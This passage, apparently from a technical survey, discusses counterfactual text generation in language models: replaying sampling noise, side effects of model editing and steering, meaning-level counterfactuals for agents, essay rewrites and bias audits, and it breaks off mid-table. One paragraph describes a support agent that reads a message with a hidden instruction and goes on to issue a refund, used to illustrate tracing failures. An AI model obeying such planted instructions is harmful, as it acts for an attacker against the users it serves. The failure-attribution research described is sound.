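The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because one changed token alters the context for all the later ones. If an edit changes the selected token in 1 per cent of draws, at least one token will change in 22 per cent of 25-token continuations and 92 per cent of 250-token continuations. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that small differences build up. An edit distance of 15 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the edit directly affected 15 per cent of the words.

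A researcher can avoid this effect by giving both models the same context and comparing their probabilities for the next token. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for random contexts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the probabilities before an edit and q for those after it, this is

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the edit changes nothing, and about 0.19 in the example with A and B. Computing it requires no sampling noise and no assumption about the sampler. But we can't tell from a value of 0.19 what a reader would notice, whereas a replay shows that a moth's range has moved to Switzerland. The two are useful together because the divergence measures the direct effect at each position and the replay shows how these effects add up over a text.

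Edit distance also counts all changes as equally bad. With instruction tuning, one replay changes Ahmed Hosny from a weightlifter to a squash player and drops his birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues say this intervention corrected errors in the original. In another pair, both versions wrongly describe an academic, one as a financial regulator and the other as a politician, so the intervention didn't obviously make the text worse.

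Whether a change counts as a side effect also depends on what the intervention was for. MEMIT has a narrow target, so a change in a sentence about moths clearly lies outside it. Honest Llama is supposed to make statements more truthful on any subject, and small models make up many details when they continue obscure Wikipedia sentences, so changing those details could be the intended effect. Gender steering should affect sentences about people, including "The film stars M. G.". Instruction tuning is supposed to change how a model writes in general, so no text clearly lies outside its target.

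A useful control would be a random change to the weights or activations, of the same size as the intervention. If random changes produced the same edit distances, the experiment would mainly show how sensitive sampled text is to any disturbance. The direction of the changes is also evidence, because an accidental early change can shift a text toward any topic. If an edit repeatedly pushes unrelated texts toward the same topic, it is probably doing more than starting cascades.

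### Replaying sentences about the Louvre

Ravfogel and colleagues also replayed sentences that the edit was supposed to change. They gave 13 openings, such as "The Louvre Pyramid in", to the original GPT2-XL and kept the 75 continuations that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After the edit, 60 per cent of the counterfactuals placed the Louvre in Rome and 40 per cent kept it in Paris.

The two-token example shows why it would be misleading to read this as a failure rate of 40 per cent. The selected sentences all mentioned Paris, so in many of them the noise probably favoured "Paris". If the original model chose "Paris" with probability 0.6 and the edited model chooses it with probability 0.3, half of the selected sentences would keep it, although only 30 per cent of fresh samples from the edited model would contain it. The gap is small if the original model was almost certain to choose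 "Paris", and it grows with the model's uncertainty.

The openings also raise the figure. Three of the 13 contain "Paris", as in "Paris is home to museums such as". The replay never changes the opening, so counterfactuals with these openings mention Paris whatever the edit did. These openings also make the model likely to describe museums in Paris. If each opening had supplied the same number of sentences, these three would account for 23 per cent of them. Their share may have been higher, because a sentence that starts with "Paris" already meets half the condition for selection.

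The counterfactuals changed much more than the name of the city. Ravfogel and colleagues measured what share of the original's tokens each replay matched before the first difference. The median was 23 per cent, compared with around 50 per cent for the Wikipedia sentences. The 50 per cent figure may combine several interventions, since four of the five Wikipedia sentences printed for the Louvre edit did not change.

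In one example, the original sentence says the Louvre stands out in the Parisian art scene and has been on the same spot since 1793. The counterfactual calls it one of the most visited museums and says it has been open for more than 2,000 years. The sentences diverge immediately after "the Louvre", which makes sense because MEMIT stores the new fact under the key for that name, so the edit alters the probabilities of every later token, not only those that name a city. The printed counterfactual doesn't name a city, so it isn't clear how Ravfogel and colleagues classified it.

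They conclude that the counterfactuals are not minimal, because an ideal edit would change only the museum's location. This standard is too strict for a sentence like the one above. The Parisian art scene and the year 1793 belong to the history of a museum in Paris, and a museum in Rome would have a different history. A claim of 2,000 years is absurd for the Louvre, but it fits what people write about buildings in Rome.

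Ravfogel and colleagues give two possible explanations for the extra changes. The edit may have side effects, or the original model may already associate certain continuations with certain places. One could help separate these explanations by replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in an original sentence and letting the unedited model continue it with the original noise. Any mention of ancient history in that continuation would come from the model's existing associations with Rome. Changes that appear only with the edited model would more likely be effects of the edit.

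### Replaying biographies with a different gender

The third experiment applied MiMiC to biographies like that of Mr Keller, the chemistry professor. The original model continued the openings of 500 biographies of men, and the steered model replayed each continuation. Of the counterfactuals, 52.2 per cent contained only female pronouns, 23.2 per cent only male pronouns, 16.6 per cent both, and 7.6 per cent neither.

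At these rates, about two thirds of the counterfactuals contain a female pronoun, but none of the five randomly chosen GPT2-XL pairs in the paper's appendix gains one. If the five examples were independent, this would happen about three times in a thousand. In one pair, the original continuation calls a Dr. Ingo Holzinger "she" and the steered version calls him "he". The steering may have worked much better on Llama than on GPT2-XL, in which case the overall percentages are a poor guide to GPT2-XL.

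Many counterfactuals also changed the professor's field. In one, research on marketing and entrepreneurship became research on childhood education. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the words whose probability changed most. Apart from pronouns, "clinical", "psychology" and "literature" were among those that became more likely, while "biostatistics", "complex" and "novel" were among those that became less likely. The researchers take the drop in "complex" and "novel" as a sign that the model encodes gender in a biased way.

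The lists are weaker evidence than they appear. "Illinois" and "Texas" rose while "Michigan" and "Purdue" fell, which looks like chance or the influence of a few biographies. The shift in fields is more likely to be real, but it could have several causes. The map may encode differences in field between male and female professors as well as gender. The model might also associate "she" with certain fields, so that changing the pronoun changes the rest of the sentence. One could test this by changing only the pronoun and replaying the noise in the unsteered model.

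### Later evidence on editing

Meng and colleagues reported that MEMIT handled about 100 times as many facts as other methods while "maintaining excellent specificity", meaning it left unrelated facts alone. The results with Wikipedia sentences partly support this claim, since the edits left most of the printed texts unchanged, but each edit changed only one fact.

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli tested what happens when edits accumulate. They used MEMIT to make edits from a set of 2,000, one at a time, to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. MEMIT still did better than ROME, which caused the model to forget almost three times as many earlier edits.

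An edited model can also retain the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) tested five editing methods on three models, using questions that require several steps of reasoning. The edited models usually gave the new fact when asked directly, but often returned to the old one when asked indirectly. The edits also disturbed related knowledge. A model might name Rome when asked which city the Louvre is in, yet still put the museum beside the Seine. This may be another reason some counterfactuals kept "Paris", since their openings led up to the museum's location in different ways.

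Researchers usually look for side effects by running standard tests before and after an edit. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), for example, combines batches of up to 2,048 edits with tests of reading and common sense. Such tests can miss changes that only appear in longer answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) used ROME to edit a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a personality test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". But its longer answers often strayed from the subject of the prompt to politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it regularly described people as political figures where the original model described them as entertainers.

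The same few topics keep recurring, which is strong evidence of a real side effect, because cascades from accidental changes would not repeatedly lead to text about Albania. This recurrence also supports Ravfogel and colleagues' decision to examine whole sentences instead of single tokens, though their 25-token continuations may have been too short to reveal this kind of drift.

### Later evidence on steering

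There is now much stronger evidence that steering has side effects than the Wikipedia experiment could provide. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models toward or away from many behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on the others. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and other behaviours showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. On Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, steering how much initiative the model takes affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only nine.

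This experiment included a control that would also have helped with the edit distances. Steering in a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007, whereas the typical significant side effect was at least 0.2, so an arbitrary disturbance of the activations can't account for the results. A language model assigned the scores, which makes them less exact than an edit distance but more closely related to meaning.

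*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares the benefits and side effects of steering with those of describing the desired behaviour in the prompt. On the two models tested, no steering method achieved more of the desired change than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both. The comparison depends on how one combines damage to language quality, abilities and safety into one score, so a user who cares about only one of these might reach a different conclusion.

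One way to limit the damage is to choose the strongest setting that leaves performance on a chosen set of tests unaffected. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) finds that settings chosen this way can still reduce the model's abilities on other tests, and advises checking a steered model on the kind of text it will have to handle.

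## An agent choosing between options: counterfactuals over meaning instead of tokens

An agent is a system that treats a language model's output as actions, such as running a search or making a move in a game. The words in the replayed sentences about the Louvre and the moths meant much the same before and after the intervention, but an agent's output often doesn't. For example, the model may answer with just the number of an option, and the same number can stand for opposite actions in two situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that replaying the noise of individual tokens is then misleading, and propose attaching the noise to the meaning of an action instead.

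### The bear and the lion

In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods. It can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3), and it picks option 2. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 means facing the lion and options 1 and 3 are the cautious ones?

Suppose the model gives the three options probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with the bear, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 with the lion. Because the new scene raises the probability of "2" and lowers the other two, counterfactual stability means that an observed "2" can't change. An agent that cautiously hid from the bear by choosing "2" is therefore certain to face the lion in the replay. If the agent had boldly faced the bear by choosing "1", the replay would choose "1" again 71 per cent of the time, and the agent would avoid the lion.

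This still describes the sampler correctly. If the program drew its tokens with Gumbel noise, it would have written "2" in the jungle. But the noise is tied to the digit and unrelated to caution, so the replay probably doesn't answer the question that someone studying the agent's behaviour would ask.

### Attaching the noise to the meaning

Pona and colleagues add a variable Y for the meaning of the action, which here is either "cautious" or "courageous". Its value depends on the action, the situation and a noise term of its own. Their method has three steps:

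1. Infer the noise of Y from the situation and the observed meaning, without using the token that expressed it.
2. Use that noise to compute what the meaning would have been in the new situation.
3. Turn the new meaning y′ back into an action a′, using the model's ordinary probabilities in the new situation s′.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) · P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

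An action therefore becomes more likely if it fits the new meaning, and actions that fit equally well keep their original proportions. If step 2 leaves several meanings possible, the method averages over them.

The paper leaves open which equation produces Y. Our example assumes that the Gumbel-max trick draws the meaning directly from its overall probabilities. With the bear, caution has probability 0.6, and we observe it. With the lion, options 1 and 3 are cautious, so caution has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. There are only two meanings and caution has become less likely, so an observed "cautious" stays cautious with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Options 1 and 3 split those two thirds three to one, and option 2 gets the remaining third.

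| Option with the lion | Meaning | Fresh noise | Same token noise | Same meaning noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | 0.3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Courageous | 0.6 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Cautious | 0.1 | 0 | 1/6 |

The last column would be the same if the agent had run from the bear instead of hiding, because step 1 uses only the meaning. The choice between options 1 and 3 is a fresh random draw, so Pona and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as being about groups of actions rather than individual ones.

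They also prove that the counterfactuals average to the model's ordinary behaviour in the new situation. In the example, an agent that had faced the bear would certainly face the lion, because courage has become more likely. Option 2 therefore has an average probability of 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, which is the model's ordinary probability of choosing it in the new situation.

Caution carries over from the bear to the lion only because we treated the choice of an option and its meaning as a single draw. If a separate equation turned options into meanings, it would contain no noise, because each option has one fixed meaning in each scene. Step 1 would then have nothing to infer, and the method would return the fresh-noise column.

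### Games, biographies and Reddit comments

The first test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games. Its makers labelled the scenes for behaviour such as killing, manipulation, stealing and physical harm. A small model, OLMo-1B, played the games, and the labels of the scene that followed each choice served as that choice's meaning. In one case, the model chose option "0", which led to physical harm. In the counterfactual scene, Pona and colleagues' method raised the probability of the options that also led to physical harm, while token-level replay raised the probability of "0".

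The paper gives three more examples but no overall score, so they show what the method does but not how often it helps. The comparison also handles new options artificially. When the second scene offers more options than the first, the token-level version sets the noise for the extra ones to zero, on the grounds that it is undefined. But a real sampler draws noise for every token in the vocabulary, including the numbers for options that the first scene didn't offer.

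The second test used gender steering again. Pona and colleagues had GPT2-XL continue the first eight tokens of each of 250 biographies. They used MiMiC to steer the model from male to female, and computed counterfactuals. They defined a biography's meaning as its subject's profession, as predicted by a classifier they had trained on 28 professions.

For the third test, they used GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled as neutral or with emotions from a list of 27. The intervention replaced the last token of the prompt with the most likely alternative, and they took the meaning of the continuation to be its emotion. They ran this test on GPT2-XL and Llama 3.2 1B.

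They repeated both text tests without predefined categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini read a batch of continuations from before and after the intervention, proposed a list of topics and assigned each continuation to one of them.

They report three measures:

- The abstraction change rate is the share of cases in which the most probable category after the intervention differs from the observed one. It averages the classifier's probabilities over several counterfactual texts, so a case can count as unchanged even if some of its texts switch category.
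- The probability increase rate is the share of cases in which the observed category is more probable in the counterfactual texts than in fresh texts from the altered model.
- Semantic tightness measures how similar the counterfactuals of one original are to each other. A separate network turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between these lists. The table gives the share of cases in which the meaning-level texts were the more similar ones.

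In the table, the meaning-level result comes before the token-level one.

| Test and model | Source of categories | Category changed | Observed category more probable | Meaning-level texts more similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Classifier | 4% / 40% | 98% / 59% | 78% |
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | GPT-4o mini | 12% / 38% | 98% / 73% | 81% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Classifier | 2% / 32% | 96% / 68% | 76% |
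| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Classifier | 5% / 37% | 97% / 67% | 72% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | GPT-4o mini | 27% / 54% | 87% / 48% | 82% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-4o mini | 41% / 67% | 75% / 47% | 80% |

Keeping the profession did not undo the steering. The mix of male and female pronouns was similar under both methods.

These scores favour the new method partly because it selects texts by category, which is also what the first two measures check. If Gumbel noise produces the meaning, the observed category is never less probable than in a fresh draw, so a rate of 98 per cent mainly shows that the estimates were accurate. The token-level rates of 47 and 48 per cent are more informative. They are about what we would expect if replaying the token noise carried over nothing about a comment's topic.

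The similarity score doesn't use the categories directly, but texts about the same profession tend to resemble each other. Token-level replay produces several different texts here only because Pona and colleagues inferred the noise by hindsight sampling. With recorded noise, it would produce the same text every time and get a perfect score.

The classifiers also make mistakes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the profession classifier scored 0.85 and the emotion classifier 0.63. In one biography printed in the paper, token-level replay supposedly turned a journalist into an attorney. The new text gives her a law degree, but it also makes her the managing editor of a weekly column and a contributor to the Huffington Post. Most readers would probably still call her a journalist, so the 40 per cent figure may overstate how often the profession changed. The meaning-level version is clearly about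 a journalist, but it shares little with the original beyond the opening words.

### What the method gives up

The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with commercial systems whose weights and sampling noise are secret. A single choice between numbered options takes little computation if the operator reveals the probabilities. Longer texts require many samples to estimate how likely each meaning is. Pona and colleagues report about four hours on a large graphics processor for each combination of model, dataset and type of category.

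The result also depends on the categories. Suppose we had sorted the actions with the lion by whether the agent moves instead of by whether it is cautious. Hiding would then be in the same category as standing still, and the same choice in the woods could lead to a different prediction for the jungle. Pona and colleagues advise against categories that are too broad or too narrow, and leave the choice to expert judgement or to the model that proposes the topics.

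Someone who wants a female version of the same journalist will want the profession held steady, but an auditor may not. If a steered model tends to give women different jobs, the auditor wants to detect that tendency, and choosing profession as the category makes it harder to see in individual pairs of texts. It should still appear in the averages, because the counterfactuals as a whole have to match what the steered model writes.

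The biggest loss is that the answer no longer describes what the actual sampler would have produced. We learn something about a person's character when they hide from a bear, but if we already know a model's weights and that it hides with probability 0.4, we learn nothing new about the model from seeing it hide once more. Caution carries over to the lion because the method assumes that the same noise governs both scenes. That assumption can make sense when the agent stands in for a person in a simulation and the noise represents a lasting trait, but it is harder to defend as a claim about the model itself.

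In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) proposes dropping the noise and treating each token as truly random. He argues that because the prompt is among the causes of every later token, the text observed under the actual prompt is not evidence about what the model would have written under a different one. On this view, a fresh run of the new prompt already counts as a counterfactual, which Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues deny. Beckers objects that their counterfactuals can depend on irrelevant details. For example, if a program takes its random seed from the clock, what it would have written under another prompt also depends on whether we imagine the day to be Tuesday or Wednesday.

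The question about this particular run still has an answer, though, since anyone with the saved noise can work it out.

If someone wants stability, Beckers would add it by removing the outcomes it forbids and rescaling the remaining probabilities. In the lion example, an agent that had been cautious would then face the lion with probability 0.6, and one that had been courageous would do so with certainty. The weighted average is 0.76, but the model faces the lion with probability 0.6. Pona and colleagues' method avoids this inconsistency.

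### When the environment is random too

The lion scene was given in advance, but many agents work in environments that respond partly by chance. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies one such agent, which configures a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, Llama 3 8B-Instruct turns it into settings, the network returns measurements, and the model writes a report. The operator may then ask what the report would have been if the request had been different.

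The method replays the saved token noise for both the settings and the report. Nobody records the randomness of the network being configured, so a neural network infers it from the settings and measurements. A simplified simulator then replays it under the new settings. The meaning of the tokens is less of a problem than in the adventure game because each setting has a fixed place in a structured command.

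In 100 test cases, GPT-4 compared three candidate reports with the true counterfactual. It judged the replayed report closest in 92 cases, the one from a fresh run of the whole system closest in eight, and the one from a fresh run with the simulator closest in none. The replay also had about half the error of a fresh run in predicting data speeds (0.15 against 0.28). The "real" network was itself a simulator, so rerunning it with the same seed gave the true counterfactual. The method used a simplified version of that same simulator, and an actual phone network would be harder to imitate.

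Farzaneh and colleagues can also produce a set of reports instead of one. They infer the network's randomness several times and keep reports that are probable enough and not too similar to those already in the set. They use 150 cases with known answers to choose thresholds that ensure, with a chosen level of confidence, that enough of the sets contain an acceptable report (for example, at least 90 per cent). This guarantee applies to requests like those 150 cases, and they use a language model to classify reports as acceptable or not.

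Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use the same idea in training. They estimate the reward another action would have earned with the same randomness in the environment, and subtract it from the actual reward. This helps separate the effect of the agent's action from chance.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Most newer methods for agents are meant to find which step caused a failure, and they generally rerun the agent without replaying its token noise. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) considers a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction, looks up an order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. The program keeps everything before a chosen step, draws that step again with fresh randomness, and runs the agent to the end many times.

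Redrawing the harmless lookup also redraws the later decision, so the lookup seems to matter too. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference. In the example, that step is the decision, because redrawing the call that issues the refund after it changes little. He notes that isolating one step's direct effect would require shared noise, which he leaves for later because sharing noise is hard once the contexts have diverged. So far he has validated the method only on small artificial systems in which he planted the cause.

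*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with corrections that a language model proposes, and treats the step as responsible for the failure if at least one correction makes the run succeed. This finds useful repairs, but a clever correction might make the run succeed even if nothing had gone wrong at that step, and trying more corrections makes this more likely. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, replays the run from there, and attributes every later difference to that document, which is valid only if nothing else varies in the rerun.

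Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily something else can vary. They ran a fixed script in place of a language model in a system whose simulated tools fail at random, saved 24 intermediate states, and restored each state five times with the same seed. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

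The saved states did not include the current position in the stream of random numbers, so each copy restarted the stream from the beginning. Chatzi and colleagues had avoided the same problem in text by saving the generator's state before every token. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all the differences disappeared. The final score was the same in every run, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the fault.

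## A student essay at a different score: counterfactuals of text that people wrote

A language model sampled every text replayed so far, so each was generated with real noise, even when nobody saved the noise. McNichols and colleagues apply the method to schoolwork. Teachers often show students an example of excellent writing, but it may differ so much from a student's own work that the student can't see how to apply it. McNichols and colleagues aim to produce the student's own text as it might have been at another score.

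### The task

One dataset, CLASSE, contains 4,689 summaries that pupils in grades 3 to 12 wrote of short reading passages. Experts scored them from 1 to 4 on five criteria: main idea, details, organization, wording and language. A typical summary has 68 words. The other dataset, DREsS, contains 2,279 essays by university students learning English. These essays have about 310 words and are scored from 1 to 5 on content, organization and language.

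The model receives the assignment, the scoring guide for one criterion, the student's text and the desired score, with an instruction to stay close to the original. McNichols and colleagues then measure two things:

- Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance, which they count in characters and normalise for length.
- Validity is the agreement between the requested score and the score from an automatic grader. They measure it with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A score that misses by two points counts four times as much as one that misses by one.

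The two goals conflict, since returning the text unchanged gives perfect similarity and the wrong score.

In one example, a pupil's summary about civil service jobs scored 3. The rewrite keeps the opening words, adds a clause about the range of jobs from clerks to law enforcement, and corrects "out ways" to "outweigh". It also mentions fair pay under the merit system twice, which the pupil did not do.

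### Recovering noise that never existed

The method treats a language model as a stand-in for the student. It assumes that the model wrote the student's text in response to a prompt with the original score, and looks for noise that would have made it choose each of the student's tokens. The variant of hindsight sampling by McNichols and colleagues uses only the largest logit, ℓmax, instead of Z, the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over the vocabulary:

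1. Draw the observed token's noise from the Gumbel distribution, restricted to values above ℓmax minus that token's own logit. Its sum is then higher than every logit.
2. For every other token, draw Gumbel noise restricted to values that keep its sum below the observed token's.

The observed token always wins, as it should, but the noise doesn't have quite the right distribution. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely, and a new prompt makes each of the nine unobserved tokens 10 per cent more likely relative to the observed one. The observed token would survive in 92 per cent of replays with standard hindsight sampling, but in 71 per cent with the variant. A token that beats nine equal rivals usually has high noise, but step 1 doesn't account for the number of rivals and tends to draw a lower value. This leaves the rivals crowded just below the winner, where a small change can put one of them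 ahead.

### Turning the noise down

During the replay, the program multiplies the noise by a number β:

token = argmaxᵢ (ℓ′ᵢ + β · gᵢ)

Here ℓ′ᵢ is the logit under the prompt with the new score, and gᵢ is the recovered noise. β = 1 gives an ordinary replay, and β = 0 gives greedy decoding. Dividing everything by β doesn't change which token is chosen, so the formula is the same as running the model at temperature β with noise recovered at temperature 1.

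This mismatch can change the text even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose "large" has probability 2/3, "big" has 1/3, and the student wrote "big". With β at 1, replaying the unchanged prompt always returns "big". With β at 0.1, the noise for "big" must exceed the noise for "large" by ten times as much as before, and the replay returns "big" in fewer than one case in 300. The main results use a β of 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays, so the noise mostly affects choices between words with nearly equal probabilities. Any tokens beyond the original's length get new noise at full strength, so the end of a longer rewrite is more random than its beginning.

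### Training and scoring

McNichols and colleagues also train the stand-in, separately for each criterion. They first train it to imitate student texts at each score. They then use direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely. Both texts in a pair were written for the same assignment, but only the preferred one received the requested score.

The grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, also trained separately for each criterion. Its agreement with human scores is 0.62 for summaries and 0.60 for essays. Two human graders agree with each other at 0.64 on the summaries, so the grader agrees with a person there about as well as a second person does. Its agreement is lower on wording, at 0.52.

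### Results

The two stand-ins were Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both small open models. The comparison methods use only prompts. One is a request for minimal edits, and another adds examples of student work at each score. In the third, identify-and-replace, the model is told to find the phrases responsible for the original score, propose small changes to them, and apply those changes. McNichols and colleagues also ran these prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger commercial model from Anthropic. Each table cell gives similarity first and validity second.

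| Method | Model | Summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-edit prompt | Llama | 0.314 / 0.183 | 0.305 / 0.188 |
| Identify-and-replace prompt | Llama | 0.498 / 0.103 | 0.308 / 0.325 |
| Identify-and-replace prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.554 / 0.434 | 0.477 / 0.405 |
| Prompt with scored examples | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.359 / 0.604 | 0.418 / 0.484 |
| Noise without training | Llama | 0.560 / 0.168 | 0.402 / 0.148 |
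| Training without noise | Llama | 0.324 / 0.688 | 0.224 / 0.608 |
| Training and noise | Llama | 0.391 / 0.668 | 0.477 / 0.404 |
| Training and noise | Qwen | 0.575 / 0.566 | 0.593 / 0.315 |

On summaries, the full method with Qwen beats identify-and-replace with Sonnet in both similarity and validity, and the full method with Llama beats the prompt with scored examples in both. On essays, identify-and-replace with Sonnet matches the full method with Llama almost exactly, though it uses no training or noise.

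The high validity comes from the training. Adding noise to the trained Llama model makes the summaries somewhat more similar to the originals and reduces validity only a little. For essays, the noise doubles the similarity but reduces validity by a third.

Some of that gain in similarity may come from the almost greedy decoding at a β of 0.05 rather than from the student's noise. A model with the student's text in its prompt may copy more of it when it decodes greedily. A run with fresh noise at the same strength would separate the two effects, but the ablation doesn't include one. The noise seems to matter at higher strengths, because raising β makes the rewrites more similar to the originals, whereas the change in temperature alone would probably make them less similar. The method also allows a wider range of trade-offs between similarity and validity than raising the logits of every word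 in the student's text.

Four people with English teaching experience each compared 50 pairs of rewrites, one from the full method and one from the minimal-edit prompt. All the rewrites were meant to earn the top score of 4, and the automatic grader gave them nearly the same average, 3.64 for the full method and 3.68 for the prompt. So a plain prompt is enough to raise the score in the case that matters most in a classroom. The prompt's low validity in the table probably comes from other target scores, including those that required making an essay worse.

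The evaluators found the full method's rewrite closer to the original in 64 comparisons and the other rewrite closer in 39, with 97 ties. They didn't find it significantly more useful for teaching (88 against 78, with 34 ties). McNichols and colleagues point out that evaluators who judged their rewrite closer usually also found it more useful (47 to 16). But in those cases they also tended to see a greater improvement in the score (44 to 17). Similarity doesn't obviously explain the greater improvement, so the evaluators may have liked some rewrites better overall.

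### Whether noise can carry a writer's style

If the recovered noise captured something about the student, replaying it should bring back some of the student's style even when the prompt doesn't contain the student's text. McNichols and colleagues tested this with the untrained Llama model and β at 1. When the prompts for both recovery and replay included the student's text, similarity was 0.612. Without the text, it was 0.331, about the same as for the minimal-edit prompt. The noise mainly helps the model stay close to the original when the original is in the prompt.

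Noise can carry a style if it persists from one token to the next, as it does in *Waste Not, Want Not*. De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore tested their method by asking models 300 questions and a paraphrase of each. They scored how similar the two answers were, with 100 for identical meaning. For the base version of Llama 3, the average rose from 71 with independent noise to 77 when the two answers shared noise at each position, and to 80 when each answer also reused noise from one token to the next. The version trained to follow instructions was already at 86 and gained less than two points.

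De Mijolla and colleagues also had Mistral 7B answer different coding questions with the same starting noise. The chance that two answers agreed on whether to begin with code or with an explanation rose from 0.50 to 0.73. The shared noise makes certain words more likely throughout. They compare this effect to people's personal preferences.

A student's habits also persist, so noise of this kind would model them better. Hindsight sampling instead assumes that the noise at each position is independent of the noise at every other. Under that assumption, a student who always writes "big" would appear to have picked the word by chance each time.

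### Rewrites that people judge

Most earlier work on counterfactual text doesn't address noise, because human readers judge the results. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each labelled with one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or a different quantity. A user can choose the kind of change and mark where it should happen. For example, "It is great for kids" can become "It is not great for children". Crowd workers thought native speakers had probably written 76 to 86 per cent of the results, depending on the dataset.

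People can then label these sentences instead of writing their own, which takes about 70 per cent less effort. Wu and colleagues used them to find weaknesses in classifiers. One classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, was correct on 91.6 per cent of the original examples but only 72.3 per cent of the altered ones whose correct answer had changed.

Stories need more reasoning because a change early on can affect the ending. *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019) sets a model the task of revising a story to fit a new condition with as few changes as possible, and provides 29,849 such revisions. *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* describes a program that starts from the original ending and accepts or rejects one small edit at a time. For example, if the new condition is that Kelly never beats the last level, one possible edit is to change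 "happy" to "sad".

Identify-and-replace belongs to the same tradition, but it uses a prompt and a general-purpose model instead of the special training data. Its results with Llama and Sonnet suggest that it depends heavily on how capable the model is.

### What the student would have written

In a classroom, a teacher grades what the student has already written, so changing the grade wouldn't change the text. The stand-in reverses this order, because the score is in its prompt and helps determine the text. Someone who asks what the student would have written at a score of 4 presumably means with more skill or effort, but the model has no variable for either.

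A related problem is that an ordinary replay keeps some things the same that should change with the student's skill. Everything about the text that the model fails to predict goes into the noise, which the replay holds fixed. If the model gives "out ways" a very low probability, the recovered noise has to favour it strongly, so a replay at full strength tends to keep the mistake, even though a more skilled writer would be less likely to make it.

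McNichols and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that students plan and revise instead of choosing one token after another, and that the noise from an untrained model mostly reflects the low probability it assigns to student writing. They describe their results as counterfactuals of the model standing in for the student, not of the student. That description is strictly true only at full strength and with correctly distributed noise. At the strengths they chose, replaying the original prompt would not reliably return the original text, so the results are better described as guided rewrites.

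A teacher can still use the rewrites to show a student a better version of the same essay. A rewrite is helpful if it is good and close to the student's own work, however the program produced it, and the teacher can check both. The rewrites can also help to test an automatic grader, since its scores for two texts show how it behaves regardless of who wrote them. A person has to confirm that each rewrite deserves a different score, because in this study another automatic grader made that judgement.

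The rewrites can't support claims about the student, such as what the student would write after another year of lessons. A school couldn't treat a difference between the rewrite and the student's next essay as a sign of cheating. The rewrites also don't explain the original grade. In the civil service example, the spelling, length and content all changed together, so we can't tell which change would have earned the extra point. To find out, we would have to change one feature at a time and have the summary graded again.

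## Auditing for bias: the same person with a different sex or race

Bias audits change one feature of a person, such as sex or race, and check whether the model's output changes. Most give the model a finished document, such as a job application, and swap the name. Replaying the sampling noise lets researchers also run the test on people the model invents.

### Fictional people from a census

Chatzi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct the prompt "Generate census data of 50 fictional people", at a temperature of 0.8. Their instructions listed ten attributes, which the models wrote in this order: age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education. They ran the prompt three times on each model. Neither model kept to 50 people, and Ministral once produced 72. After discarding people with an income of zero,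 Chatzi and colleagues had 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral.

For each person, they replaced the sex or race with each alternative in turn and had the model regenerate the later attributes with the original noise. Suppose the model generated a 41-year-old female accountant who earns $62,000. The replay gives the income the model would have generated for her if her sex had been male.

This question has two versions. The total effect of sex on income includes every route by which sex affects income, for example through a different occupation. The direct effect is the change in income when sex changes but the attributes in between, such as occupation, stay the same. The table shows how Chatzi and colleagues computed each one.

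| Attribute | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
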